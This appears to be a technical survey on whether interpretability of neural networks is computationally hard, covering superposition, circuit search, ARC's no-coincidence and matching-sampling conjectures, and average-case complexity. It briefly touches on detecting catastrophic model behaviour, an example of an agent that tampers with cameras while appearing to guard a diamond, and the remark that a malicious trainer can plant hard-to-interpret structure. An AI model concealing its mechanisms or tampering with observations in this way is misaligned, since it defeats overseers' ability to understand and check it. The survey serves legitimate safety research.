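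In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit prove that a network needs at least on the order of M log M parameters and √(M log M) neurons for a broad class of tasks, including computing "and" for a chosen list of M pairs. For a million pairs, this is about 20 million parameters and 4,500 neurons, up to constant factors. The bound holds essentially because the weights have to record which pairs are on the list. Hänni and colleagues' network always computes every pair, so it has no list to record and can use fewer neurons than this formula suggests. Storing M features without computing with them takes only on the order of log M neurons.

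In the 10,000-neuron example, each neuron helps with about 5,000 pairs, so knowing what one neuron responds to explains little. The computation is also redundant, because if the network counts any average of at least 0.5 as "yes", any 50 of the 100 neurons for a pair are enough when both its features are on. That gives about 10²⁹ equally small circuits, but finding one is easy because any 50 neurons will do, so entanglement does not by itself imply computational hardness.

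### Recovering features with a dictionary

The usual reply to superposition is that an analyst can recover the features and look for circuits among them instead of among neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each pattern of activity as a combination of a few of them. With enough examples from the two-neuron layer above, it could learn the five arrows, because most inputs contain at most one feature.

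The dictionary could still misread some inputs. The arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to an arrow that points the same way as feature 2's and is 0.62 times as long. If features can vary in strength, features 1 and 3 together produce the same activity as a weaker feature 2, so no dictionary can distinguish the two cases. The dictionary will normally represent this activity with feature 2 alone, because that description is sparser.

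Real dictionaries also leave out a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues (2025) list several problems, including high reconstruction errors, the assumption that features correspond to linear directions, and the lack of an explanation for how those directions are arranged relative to one another. The poor result that Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) cite for a dictionary of 16 million units in GPT-4 suggests that what the dictionary leaves out matters for the model's performance.

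A dictionary also describes a layer's activity, not the computation that produces it. In the example with 1,000 features, a dictionary might find a direction for each pair, but an analyst would still have to work out how the 10,000 shared neurons compute the pairs. Dictionaries therefore handle distributed representation well, but interaction between mechanisms only partly. Parameter decomposition tries to address this limitation by dividing the weights themselves.

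### Arithmetic by heuristics

Some evidence that language models have fractured mechanisms comes from their mistakes. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They consider this clear evidence that the model used different procedures for different objects. But a single procedure could also fail if the model represented the numbers less accurately in one context, so behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean either that it had one general procedure or that its separate procedures covered more cases.

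Evidence from inside models is stronger. Kumar and colleagues cite *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024), which found that language models do arithmetic with many heuristics, such as rules that apply only when a number falls within a certain range. Kumar and colleagues also mention a model trained on the board game Othello that tracked the board with many local rules. One rule applied only if a player had just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 were occupied.

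Rules like these can be redundant. Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 using four rules:

- the answer is between 90 and 99
- the answer ends in 5
- the answer is between 93 and 97
- the answer is divisible by 5

All four rules together leave 95 as the only possible answer, and so do the first and second, the second and third, or the third and fourth. Removing any one rule therefore doesn't change the answer, and the model has three minimal circuits of two rules each. Each rule excludes some wrong answers, and the smallest circuit is the smallest set of rules that excludes them all. Finding it is a very easy Set Cover problem. A large collection of overlapping heuristics could contain harder ones, but Nikankin and colleagues did not show that it does.

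Several rules can also contribute to an answer without being redundant. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. Neither path is enough alone because "about 92" does not identify the answer and "ends in 5" fits many numbers. An analyst who knows both paths understands a good part of the calculation. Heuristics can therefore look untidy to a programmer and still form a readable circuit.

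Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition provides newer evidence of unwanted interaction. Its six-part circuit for "her" worked alone but failed when certain other parts were restored. This is a problem for any search that tests a circuit with everything else removed, because that test also removes the interference the network normally has to overcome.

### Backup components

Redundancy is easiest to see when a model compensates for damage. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Several attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled these heads, other heads took over much of the copying, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. McGrath and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer in a larger language model and found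 that a later layer made up for part of the loss. They called this compensation the *Hydra effect*.

Suppose a main component adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a backup component adds ReLU(3 − m), where m is the main component's output. Normally, m is 3 and the backup adds nothing. If an analyst removes the main component, m becomes 0 and the backup adds 3, so the score stays the same. Removing only the backup also changes nothing. An analyst who tests components one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both lowers the score by 3.

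A search for a sufficient circuit could return either the main component or its backup, since each is sufficient alone. But a circuit that contains only the backup describes a mechanism that contributes nothing when the network is intact.

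## The view that explanations exist but need not be readable by people

In the last two arguments, the test of a network is whether an analyst could separate its parts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, thinks a network can fail this test completely and still have an explanation. A trained language model predicts text far better than a network with random weights. Chance cannot plausibly account for the difference, so something in the model's structure must.

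ARC doubts that people could read a full account of a trained network's structure. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation is a text in some formal language, possibly as long and as incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would read the explanation and use it to answer questions about the network, such as how often the network will do something catastrophic.

In the discussion below *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC gives the example of a network that plays chess. The explanation should predict how often the network beats another program, using less computation than playing the games, but nobody could use it to explain the rules of chess to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism asks for explanations that people can understand. ARC could be right even if that principle is false, and an analyst who wants a small, readable circuit might gain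 little from ARC's success.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The idea that surprising facts have reasons comes from mathematics, where Timothy Gowers calls it the no-coincidence principle. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. In 2023, ARC formalized this principle as the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*, which concerns reversible circuits. These are logic circuits in which every gate can be undone, so no two inputs give the same output.

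Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V accepts
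- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The advice string plays the part of the explanation. Property P plays the part of the coincidence, because a random circuit is extremely unlikely to have it. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of all possible strings, each of these inputs has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about

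(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 5, this is about one in 10¹⁴, and for n = 10, about one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have the property anyway. A circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros at the end into n ones, so it has property P for an obvious reason, which an advice string could encode. The conjecture states that every circuit with the property has some such reason that is short enough to write down and check.

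ARC first tried a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. A verifier could handle most such cases without any explanation by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Random testing doesn't work for property P, because a typical circuit without the property violates it on only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs.

### How the conjecture steps back from the worst case

The 99% figure allows V to make mistakes. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, whatever the advice, the advice string would be a proof and property P would be in NP. Property P is already in coNP, since a single input is enough to show that a circuit lacks it.

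Deciding whether a circuit has property P is also among the hardest problems in coNP. Given any logical formula F on n bits, one can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The circuit changes nothing if F(x) is true and flips every bit of z if F(x) is false. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when F(x) is true. The circuit therefore has property P exactly when F is never true, and deciding whether a formula is never true is coNP-complete. If property P were in NP, every problem in coNP would be too, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, an error-free verifier exists. Most theorists believe the two classes differ.

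So the conjecture makes a worst-case requirement in only one direction. V has to accept some explanation for every circuit with the property, however contrived, but it may also accept explanations for some circuits without it. An accepted explanation can therefore be quite weak evidence that a circuit has the property. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n with no discernible pattern. Only 2ⁿ different endings matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of causing a failure, so the circuit has property P with probability of about 1/e, or 37%. When it does, the unchanged bits are the only reason anyone could give. V must accept that reason, and it would accept the same reason for similar circuits that lack the property.

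Nobody has proved the conjecture. ARC suspects that, if true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Even a proof would not provide a way to find the advice string.

### Wide random networks as a baseline

The argument about circuits relies on knowing what a random circuit does. The same argument about neural networks requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent. An October 2025 paper by Dunbar and Aaronson, cited in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), proposes wide networks as a baseline for the conjecture and studies how the covariances between outputs decay with depth.

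The choice of neuron makes a large difference here. In a very wide ReLU network with random weights, two inputs of equal length at right angles to each other produce responses with a correlation of 1/π, or 0.32, after one layer. The correlation is 0.49 after two layers and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input, so a property such as "the output is always positive" would not be a great coincidence.

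The correlation arises because a ReLU's output is never negative. Its average over a typical spread of inputs is 0.40, and this shared average makes the responses similar. If each neuron subtracts 0.40 from its output, inputs at right angles stay uncorrelated through every layer, and inputs that start out similar become less so. Such a network is a much better stand-in for a random circuit.

### Matching random sampling

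The conjecture says only that a verifier could recognise an explanation. ARC's more recent *matching sampling principle* concerns what one could do with it. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs, which is very slow for rare events. ARC illustrates the alternative with a program that classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds on one input in a million, and someone who understands the network knows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

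10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this probability by sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. But the second method works only if the structural claim is true. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

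The principle itself makes a more modest claim, because some networks have little structure to exploit. Let M be a type of network, θ its weights and π an explanation no longer than a constant multiple of θ. The network takes a context c and a random input x. The principle states that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π, such that for every error tolerance ε, G runs in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times and satisfies

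E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)],

where μ(c) is the network's true average output in context c. The right-hand side is the error that 1/ε² random samples would give. The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, π could simply state the answer, but a short string cannot list the answers for a huge number of contexts.

G must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes n on/off inputs, a first analysis suggests an average output of 0, and runs on 100 different inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, counting the 100 observed outputs and keeping the estimated average of 0 for the remaining inputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet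 a mathematical conjecture.

The hardness theorems do not conflict with the principle. Sampling already meets the limits on time and error for every network, so P ≠ NP cannot rule out a method that does as well. ARC wants to estimate a network's average output, which is a different problem from answering the circuit queries. For example, the 11-neuron Set Cover network only copies its input bit, so its average output is ½, and calculating this does not require finding the smallest cover. Even if ARC succeeds, then, its estimator would not necessarily find minimum circuits.

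### Explaining a network while it trains

An explanation that exists may still be impossible to find. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, which it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed into a network's weights. Under this version, every such T has an explaining algorithm E that receives the same seed and produces the explanation π in at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. The estimates then have to match sampling on average over seeds. If E took exactly as long as T, producing and explaining a network would take twice as long as producing it alone.

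Because E has the seed, it can follow the whole training process and record structure as it forms, which can be much easier than starting from the finished network. For example, no one knows an efficient method for factoring large numbers, but someone who saw two primes being multiplied already knows the factors of the product. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account of the agenda, illustrates this with *indistinguishability obfuscation*. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be rewritten so that an efficient observer learns nothing from the code beyond what the program does. If someone obfuscated a network's weights in this way, it might still be possible to understand the network by watching it form, even though studying the finished network would be hopeless.

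Using the training history departs from the hardness theorems, which assume the analyst has only the finished network. But it doesn't follow that the history helps with every query. Someone could watch an engineer build a large Set Cover network, know which sets it contains, and still be no closer to finding the smallest cover.

### Results for random networks

By late 2025, ARC had reported mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several random problems. One problem was to estimate how often a random direction lies on the right side of every plane in a random set. Others involved random logical formulas and random matrices. For networks with random weights, ARC had an experiment and a sketch of a proof.

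The full result for random networks followed in May 2026. Wu and colleagues estimate a multilayer perceptron's average output on Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs without running it on any inputs. They describe the distribution of the neurons' activity at the first layer, use it to calculate the distribution at the second, and continue layer by layer to the output. A simple version would track only averages. If a ReLU neuron's total input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 0.40, and the average total inputs to the next layer can be calculated from such averages and the weights.

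Tracking only averages is not enough, because a later neuron's average output also depends on the variance of its input, and neurons with shared inputs vary together. For example, if x is a standard Gaussian, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| and has variance 0.36. If the two neurons were independent, the variance would be 0.68, but only one neuron is active at a time. Wu and colleagues therefore also track covariances and higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. With cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

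For a fixed depth and a sufficiently small error ε, the best version provably takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling, though the theory implies that it would outperform sampling at a greater width.

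The results for rare events are more relevant to ARC's purpose. The method estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

This is strong evidence that analysing weights can beat sampling, which was far from obvious, but it is weaker evidence for ARC's view of trained networks. The explanation π can be left empty for a random network because the network has no learned structure to describe, so these results do not test whether such structure can be found and used. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the training was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest that this may be because their guarantees hold only for random weights, not partly trained ones.

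### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of very small trained networks for testing whether anyone can fully explain one. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The task is easy to program, and the inputs come from a known Gaussian distribution.

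The smallest of the three networks ARC discusses has ten weights and takes two numbers as input. It divides the possible inputs into six regions and computes a linear function in each. By checking the regions one by one, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach similar precision.

ARC also asks how much luck such an explanation leaves unaccounted for. The explanation here relies on 18 yes/no facts about the weights and the linear functions, which count as one bit each, and two near-equalities that would each arise by chance about once in 2,000 cases, which count as 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. ARC counts this as full understanding because training plausibly needed about as many bits to select these weights. In a much deeper network, the number of regions and the number of facts to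 check would both grow exponentially.

ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for a network with 32 weights and 98.5% accuracy, and its estimate roughly matched sampling. The third network has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and others find the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this idea to write a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are more densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the hand-written ones.

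This network has only 432 weights, but ARC does not have an estimate of its accuracy that competes with sampling, and says that producing one would be a "major research breakthrough". ARC would have accepted an explanation that no person could follow, which suggests that trained networks can be hard to explain even when the explanation need not be readable.

### Finding explanations and deciding what to explain

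In *Returning to ARC*, written on becoming ARC's executive director, Christiano (2026) separates two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network is not much harder than training it. Christiano puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50", and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the first bet is right, trained networks have explanations, but an analyst who wants to find them in practice needs the second to be right too.

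Christiano draws some hope for the second bet from the history of mathematics, where people have generally managed to explain by hand the patterns they found by hand. He hopes that gradient descent, which finds far more complicated patterns, can also find their explanations. The comparison is suggestive, but mathematicians partly choose which patterns to study, and may tend to notice the ones they have some chance of explaining.

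The most detailed criticism is *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* by Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher. Matolcsi points out that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occurred together in its training data, and they occurred together because of world history. An explanation has to treat such facts as given. But if it can also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it is useless for safety, and Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may treat as given.

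A related problem is how to use limited search time. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. A search for the best explanation might use up its time rediscovering gravity, which the model never knew, before finding anything relevant to safety. Matolcsi also worries about explanations that refer to goals. "The guard is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the guard protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

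ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections. In a 2026 reply below the same post, ARC accepts part of the criticism and changes its plan. It now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For instance, an explanation of a chess program should predict how much losing a queen lowers the program's chance of winning, rather than treat the queen's value as a brute fact. An explanation can take only facts about the outside world as given, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer plans to ration the explanation's effort among specific questions. The explanation should cover all the learned structure, and the estimator can work out finer details as it gets more compute.

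This is a clearer answer than the one Matolcsi had to work with, though it makes the task larger. ARC has hardly tested it, and the 432-weight network is hard to explain even though its inputs come from a known distribution, so the difficulty starts before an explanation has to account for the outside world. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into useful advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

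After 15 months at ARC, Matolcsi concluded in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that either ARC's research direction is "fundamentally unsound" or Matolcsi still misunderstood the basics. ARC's current goals make the disagreement easier to settle. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. A method that matched sampling on the 432-weight network and others like it would be the first substantial evidence that ARC can find explanations for structure produced by training, not just do without explanations when there is no such structure.

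## What a hardness proof for trained networks would need

ARC's "train and explain" principle only has to hold on average over the random seeds of training. One can relax the circuit queries similarly, by asking only for a method that works on most of the networks that training produces. The existing hardness theorems do not rule out such a method. To rule it out, a theorem would have to state which networks it covers and show that hard ones are common among them.

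### A query and a distribution

In average-case complexity, a *distributional problem* is a pair (L, D), where L is a yes/no problem and D is a rule for drawing random instances of each size n. For circuits, L could be the question of whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for a given input. D could draw instances by training a network of size n from a random seed, then picking an input from the test data.

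Theorists usually require D to be *samplable*, meaning that an efficient randomised program can generate its instances. Training is such a program, since it takes a random seed and returns weights in a reasonable time. But D has to cover every n, and a single language model is only one instance, so someone would have to specify how the architecture, the data and the length of training change as n grows.

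"Efficient on average" is also surprisingly tricky to define. Suppose a method takes n² steps on every n-bit instance except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. If all instances are equally likely, the exception adds only 1 to the average. A second method that takes the square of the first one's time should count as efficient too, but its exception takes 4ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average. Levin's 1986 definition, which *Average-Case Complexity* explains in an equivalent form, avoids this problem by requiring that the probability of taking more than T steps be at most a polynomial in n divided by Tᶜ, for some constant c > 0. Very slow instances can exist, but the longer they take, the rarer they must be.

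An analyst would much prefer a method that sometimes returns no answer to one that sometimes returns a wrong answer. If an exact search runs out of time, the analyst knows that it has failed, and can train 1,000 networks, run the search on each, and count the failures. If a search returns a circuit twice as large as necessary, the analyst can't tell from the result that it has failed.

### What a reduction would have to output

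The usual way to prove average-case hardness is to start from a problem that is already hard on average and translate its instances into instances of the new problem. In the worst-case theory, the translation only has to preserve the answer. Here it must also produce instances that are not much more likely than they would be under the new problem's own distribution. If the new problem is a query about trained networks, every network N has to satisfy

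Pr[the translation outputs N] ≤ p(n) · Pr[training outputs N],

where p is some polynomial. The survey calls this condition *domination*. Suppose p(n) is 1,000 and a method fails on one trained network in a million. It then fails on at most one in a thousand of the translated problems. A method that did well on trained networks would therefore also do well on the original problem, which is supposed to be impossible.

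The Set Cover network from the first section does not meet this condition. All its connections have a weight of exactly 1, and training from random weights practically never produces thousands of identical weights. A suitable reduction would have to output networks with irregular weights like those that training produces, and the smallest circuit in each network would still have to reveal the solution to a hard problem.

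One could try to do this by encoding the hard problem in a dataset and training a network on it. The proof would then have to establish the wiring that training produces from that dataset, and current theory can do that only in very simple cases. The dataset would also have to resemble ordinary data, because D includes the choice of data.

Showing that circuit queries are hard on average for *some* distribution is much easier. According to the survey, if any problem in NP is hard on average for a samplable distribution, then so is every NP-hard problem, though the distribution may be very unnatural. Almost all of cryptography depends on NP problems that are hard on average in this way. One could, for example, generate a random code-breaking problem and translate it into a network whose minimum circuit reveals the key. An efficient program can generate any number of these networks, but it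 does not produce them by training.

The theory offers much less when both the problem and the distribution are natural. Theorists believe certain random logical formulas are hard to solve, but they have not proved this from the general theory. Other problems are easy. *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (Hirahara, 2021) gives the example of finding a path that visits every point of a graph exactly once. This problem is NP-complete, but a known method solves it in expected linear time on random graphs.

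### Why P ≠ NP may not be enough

Another obstacle for a proof that assumes only P ≠ NP is that it would have to convert any method that works on most trained networks into one that solves every Set Cover problem. The conversion would have to apply the method to random networks, because a predictable list might contain only the few on which the method fails.

Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that such a converter is unlikely to exist if it is *non-adaptive*, meaning that it writes down all its questions before it sees any answers. Their proof extends an argument by Feigenbaum and Fortnow, who assumed that the distribution of the questions does not depend on the problem being solved. Suppose the converter asks ten questions, each of which has a 30% chance of having the answer "yes". Someone who wants to convince a sceptic that a Set Cover problem has *no* small cover can proceed as follows:

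- The sceptic runs the converter 20,000 times and sends over all the questions.
- The other person answers them and backs up every "yes" with evidence, which is possible because the query is in NP.
- The sceptic checks the evidence, the results of the runs and the number of "yes" answers to each of the ten questions, which should be about 6,000.

The other person passes the test if they answer honestly. They cannot fake a "yes", but they can falsely answer "no". To make every run come out wrong, they need at least 20,000 false answers. At least 2,000 of these must be to the same one of the ten questions, so that question's count of "yes" answers falls to about 4,000 and the sceptic notices.

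With some fixed advice for each problem size, this procedure would give "no" answers to NP-complete problems short, checkable evidence. Theorists do not expect such evidence to exist, because it would collapse the *polynomial hierarchy*, the ladder of classes that begins with NP and Σp2, to its third level. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that the conclusion still holds when the questions depend on the problem. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) states their theorem for uniformly random instances and notes that it extends to any samplable distribution. The theorem therefore applies to the local minimum-circuit query on trained networks, but not to the global query, because the global query is not known to be in NP.

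A converter has two remaining ways around the barrier. It could choose later questions based on earlier answers, or it could exploit the speed of the method it uses. Hirahara uses the second to show that if some NP problem takes more than 2^(O(n/log n)) time in the worst case, then some NP problem is hard on average for every method whose running time one can estimate in advance. Whether P ≠ NP alone implies average-case hardness is still open.

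Ilango and Lombardi (2025), in *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity*, point out that, as far as anyone knows, NP could be easy on average and still exponentially hard in the worst case. They also show that sufficiently secure indistinguishability obfuscation, the program-scrambling method mentioned in the previous section, can turn worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. But the average-case hardness again holds for some efficiently generated distribution that nobody has linked to training.

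A proof about trained networks could avoid the barrier by starting from a stronger assumption, such as the average-case hardness of breaking a particular code. Domination would still be the main difficulty.

### When simple instances are the hard ones

Average-case and worst-case difficulty provably coincide when each n-bit instance x has probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest description of x. This distribution resembles the one behind the simplicity argument.

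Suppose an efficient method fails on less than 1/n³ of the instances drawn from this distribution. If it fails at all for some large n, then the first n-bit instance in alphabetical order on which it fails has a short description, namely "the first n-bit instance on which this method fails". This description takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits to specify n, plus a fixed number of bits. The instance therefore has a probability of at least 1/(n (log₂ n)²), up to a constant factor. For large n, this is more than 1/n³, which contradicts the assumption. So the method fails on at most finitely many instances, and the problem is easy even in the worst case.

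If training followed this distribution exactly, circuit queries on trained networks would be as hard on average as they are in the worst case. Most hard networks would be extremely rare, but the few with very short descriptions would be common enough that no method could be efficient on average. Real training differs because finding the first network on which a method fails can take exponential time, so a fast training program may never produce it. The data also limit which networks appear. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a bias towards short descriptions is enough on its own to make circuit queries easy.

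### Adding noise to the worst case

*Smoothed analysis* is a compromise between the worst case and the average case. An adversary chooses an instance x, and random noise then changes it slightly. The smoothed running time is the expected time for the adversary's best choice,

maxₓ E_g[T(x + σg)],

where g is the noise and σ is its size. A method counts as efficient if this is polynomial in both n and 1/σ. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced the idea in 2001 to explain the simplex method for linear programming, which is fast in practice but takes exponential time on some carefully constructed problems. A little noise is enough to spoil those constructions.

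Noise in the weights does not spoil the constructed Set Cover network. If it did, that would be a good reason to expect trained networks to be easier. Suppose a network has 100 sets and 100 elements, and each threshold is halfway between the totals it has to separate, at 0.5 for an element neuron and 99.5 for the output neuron. Suppose noise with σ = 0.001 is then added to every weight, including the zero weights between sets and the elements they do not contain. Whichever neurons a circuit keeps, the noise practically never changes a neuron's total by more than 0.1, so every neuron still switches on in the same cases and the smallest circuit still gives the smallest cover. This works at any size if σ shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the network. A method that was efficient in the smoothed sense would therefore solve Set Cover in expected polynomial time.

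Noise affects a ReLU network with a real-valued output differently. Removing any neuron that contributes to the output on the given input will almost certainly change the output by a tiny amount. A circuit that matches the output exactly must therefore contain all of these neurons, which makes it easy to find but not very informative. A useful theorem about trained networks would have to require only that the circuit give the same class label, or allow a small difference in the output.

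One can also let the adversary choose the network and randomise only its input. *Interactive Classification 5*, by Wäldchen, discusses this for queries about input features. Finding the smallest set of input values that nearly fixes a network's decision is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee an answer much better than returning the whole input. But Blanc and colleagues (2021) showed that for a random input, one can usually find such a set efficiently, and its size is at most polynomial in the size of the smallest one. Wäldchen considers these sets too large to be useful unless the smallest one is orders of magnitude smaller than the input. The result does not cover circuits, but it shows that a hard query can become feasible when the adversary no longer controls the input.

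### Does gradient descent exclude constructed networks?

Training starts from random weights, so one could hope that gradient descent never reaches the networks in the hardness proofs.

Gradient descent fails to learn some functions that a network can compute. One example is the parity of a set S of inputs, each 1 or −1, which is the product of those inputs. A network with one hidden layer of |S| + 1 ReLU neurons can compute it exactly, but Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that gradient descent with a little random noise, starting from Gaussian weights, fails to learn it. If S is large enough, the correlation between the network's output and the parity stays below e^(−|S|/18) unless training takes exponentially many steps.

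The gradient for a hidden neuron depends on how well the neuron's on/off pattern matches the parity of the inputs in S. For a neuron with random weights and no bias, the average squared match is less than 6e^(−|S|/4), which is below 10⁻¹⁰ when S contains 100 inputs. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about which way to change the weights, and they change at random.

This proof is also a useful model for a theorem about circuit queries. Earlier results showed only that every algorithm of a certain type fails on some parity, which left open why training fails on a particular one, such as the parity of all the inputs. Shoshani and Shamir explained such a failure by fixing the type of network, the training method and the starting distribution. They had to fix these because, for any single function, there is an algorithm that learns it by simply returning it. Similarly, no single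 network is hard to interpret for a program that already stores the answer.

But parities are weak evidence that training avoids wiring that is hard to interpret. The Set Cover network only copies a bit, which gradient descent can easily learn to do, so if training avoids this network, it is not because the function is hard to learn.

Gradient descent also does not rule out particular wiring by itself. If someone starts from a ReLU version of the Set Cover network and trains it to copy its input bit, the error is already zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and training leaves the constructed network unchanged.

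Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that gradient descent can emulate any efficient learning algorithm if it uses one example at a time and starts from a specially built network. The starting network does not depend on the function to be learned, and the emulation tolerates some noise. Gradient descent can even learn parities this way. Each example gives one equation about which inputs the parity depends on, and the network can store these equations in its weights and solve them.

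Batch size also matters. If each step uses the average gradient over all possible examples, with a tiny amount of noise, then for large enough n, no starting network of polynomial size can learn a random parity on n input bits in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average gradient hardly depends on which one is the target, although a single example still carries usable information about it.

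So the claim that training avoids constructed networks depends on ordinary initial weights and ordinary data, and neither has an agreed formal definition. Independent Gaussian weights are a reasonable stand-in for ordinary initial weights, although developers often continue training from an existing model. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from Gaussian weights fails on any target with which random networks have an extremely small average squared correlation. If true, this would help identify functions that training cannot learn, but it would not describe the internal structure of the networks that training produces when it succeeds.

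Ordinary data are harder to define. Shoshani and Shamir use uniformly random strings of 1 and −1, which hardly resemble text or photographs. Without a better definition, we cannot say precisely what a theorem about "trained networks" should cover. Any definition would also have to exclude deliberate manipulation, because a malicious trainer can plant hard structure in a network.

### The precedent of NP-hard training

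People who doubt that the hardness theorems matter often point out that training is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent reliably succeeds in practice. Wäldchen draws the same comparison and notes that test data can confirm that a trained classifier is accurate. An analyst could likewise search for an explanation with a heuristic and check the result afterwards.

Training neural networks is provably hard in the worst case, yet it routinely succeeds in practice. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2024) lists hardness proofs going back to 1988, including some for networks with a single hidden ReLU neuron. The circuit theorems therefore need not be a practical limit on interpretability, but gradient descent succeeds partly for reasons that do not apply to interpretability.

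The first reason, touched on in the first section, is that a trainer can add neurons and an analyst cannot. With real-valued weights and more hidden neurons than training examples, some setting of the weights always fits the data. It is also easy to find one. Project the inputs onto a random direction, so that each becomes a number t, and add one neuron for each change of slope. If the inputs are at t = 1, 2 and 3 and the targets are 5, 3 and 4, then

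f(t) = 5 − 2 ReLU(t − 1) + 3 ReLU(t − 2)

fits all three. This function might do badly on new data, but fitting the examples is no longer a hard problem. For the analyst, the extra neurons only mean more circuits to search through.

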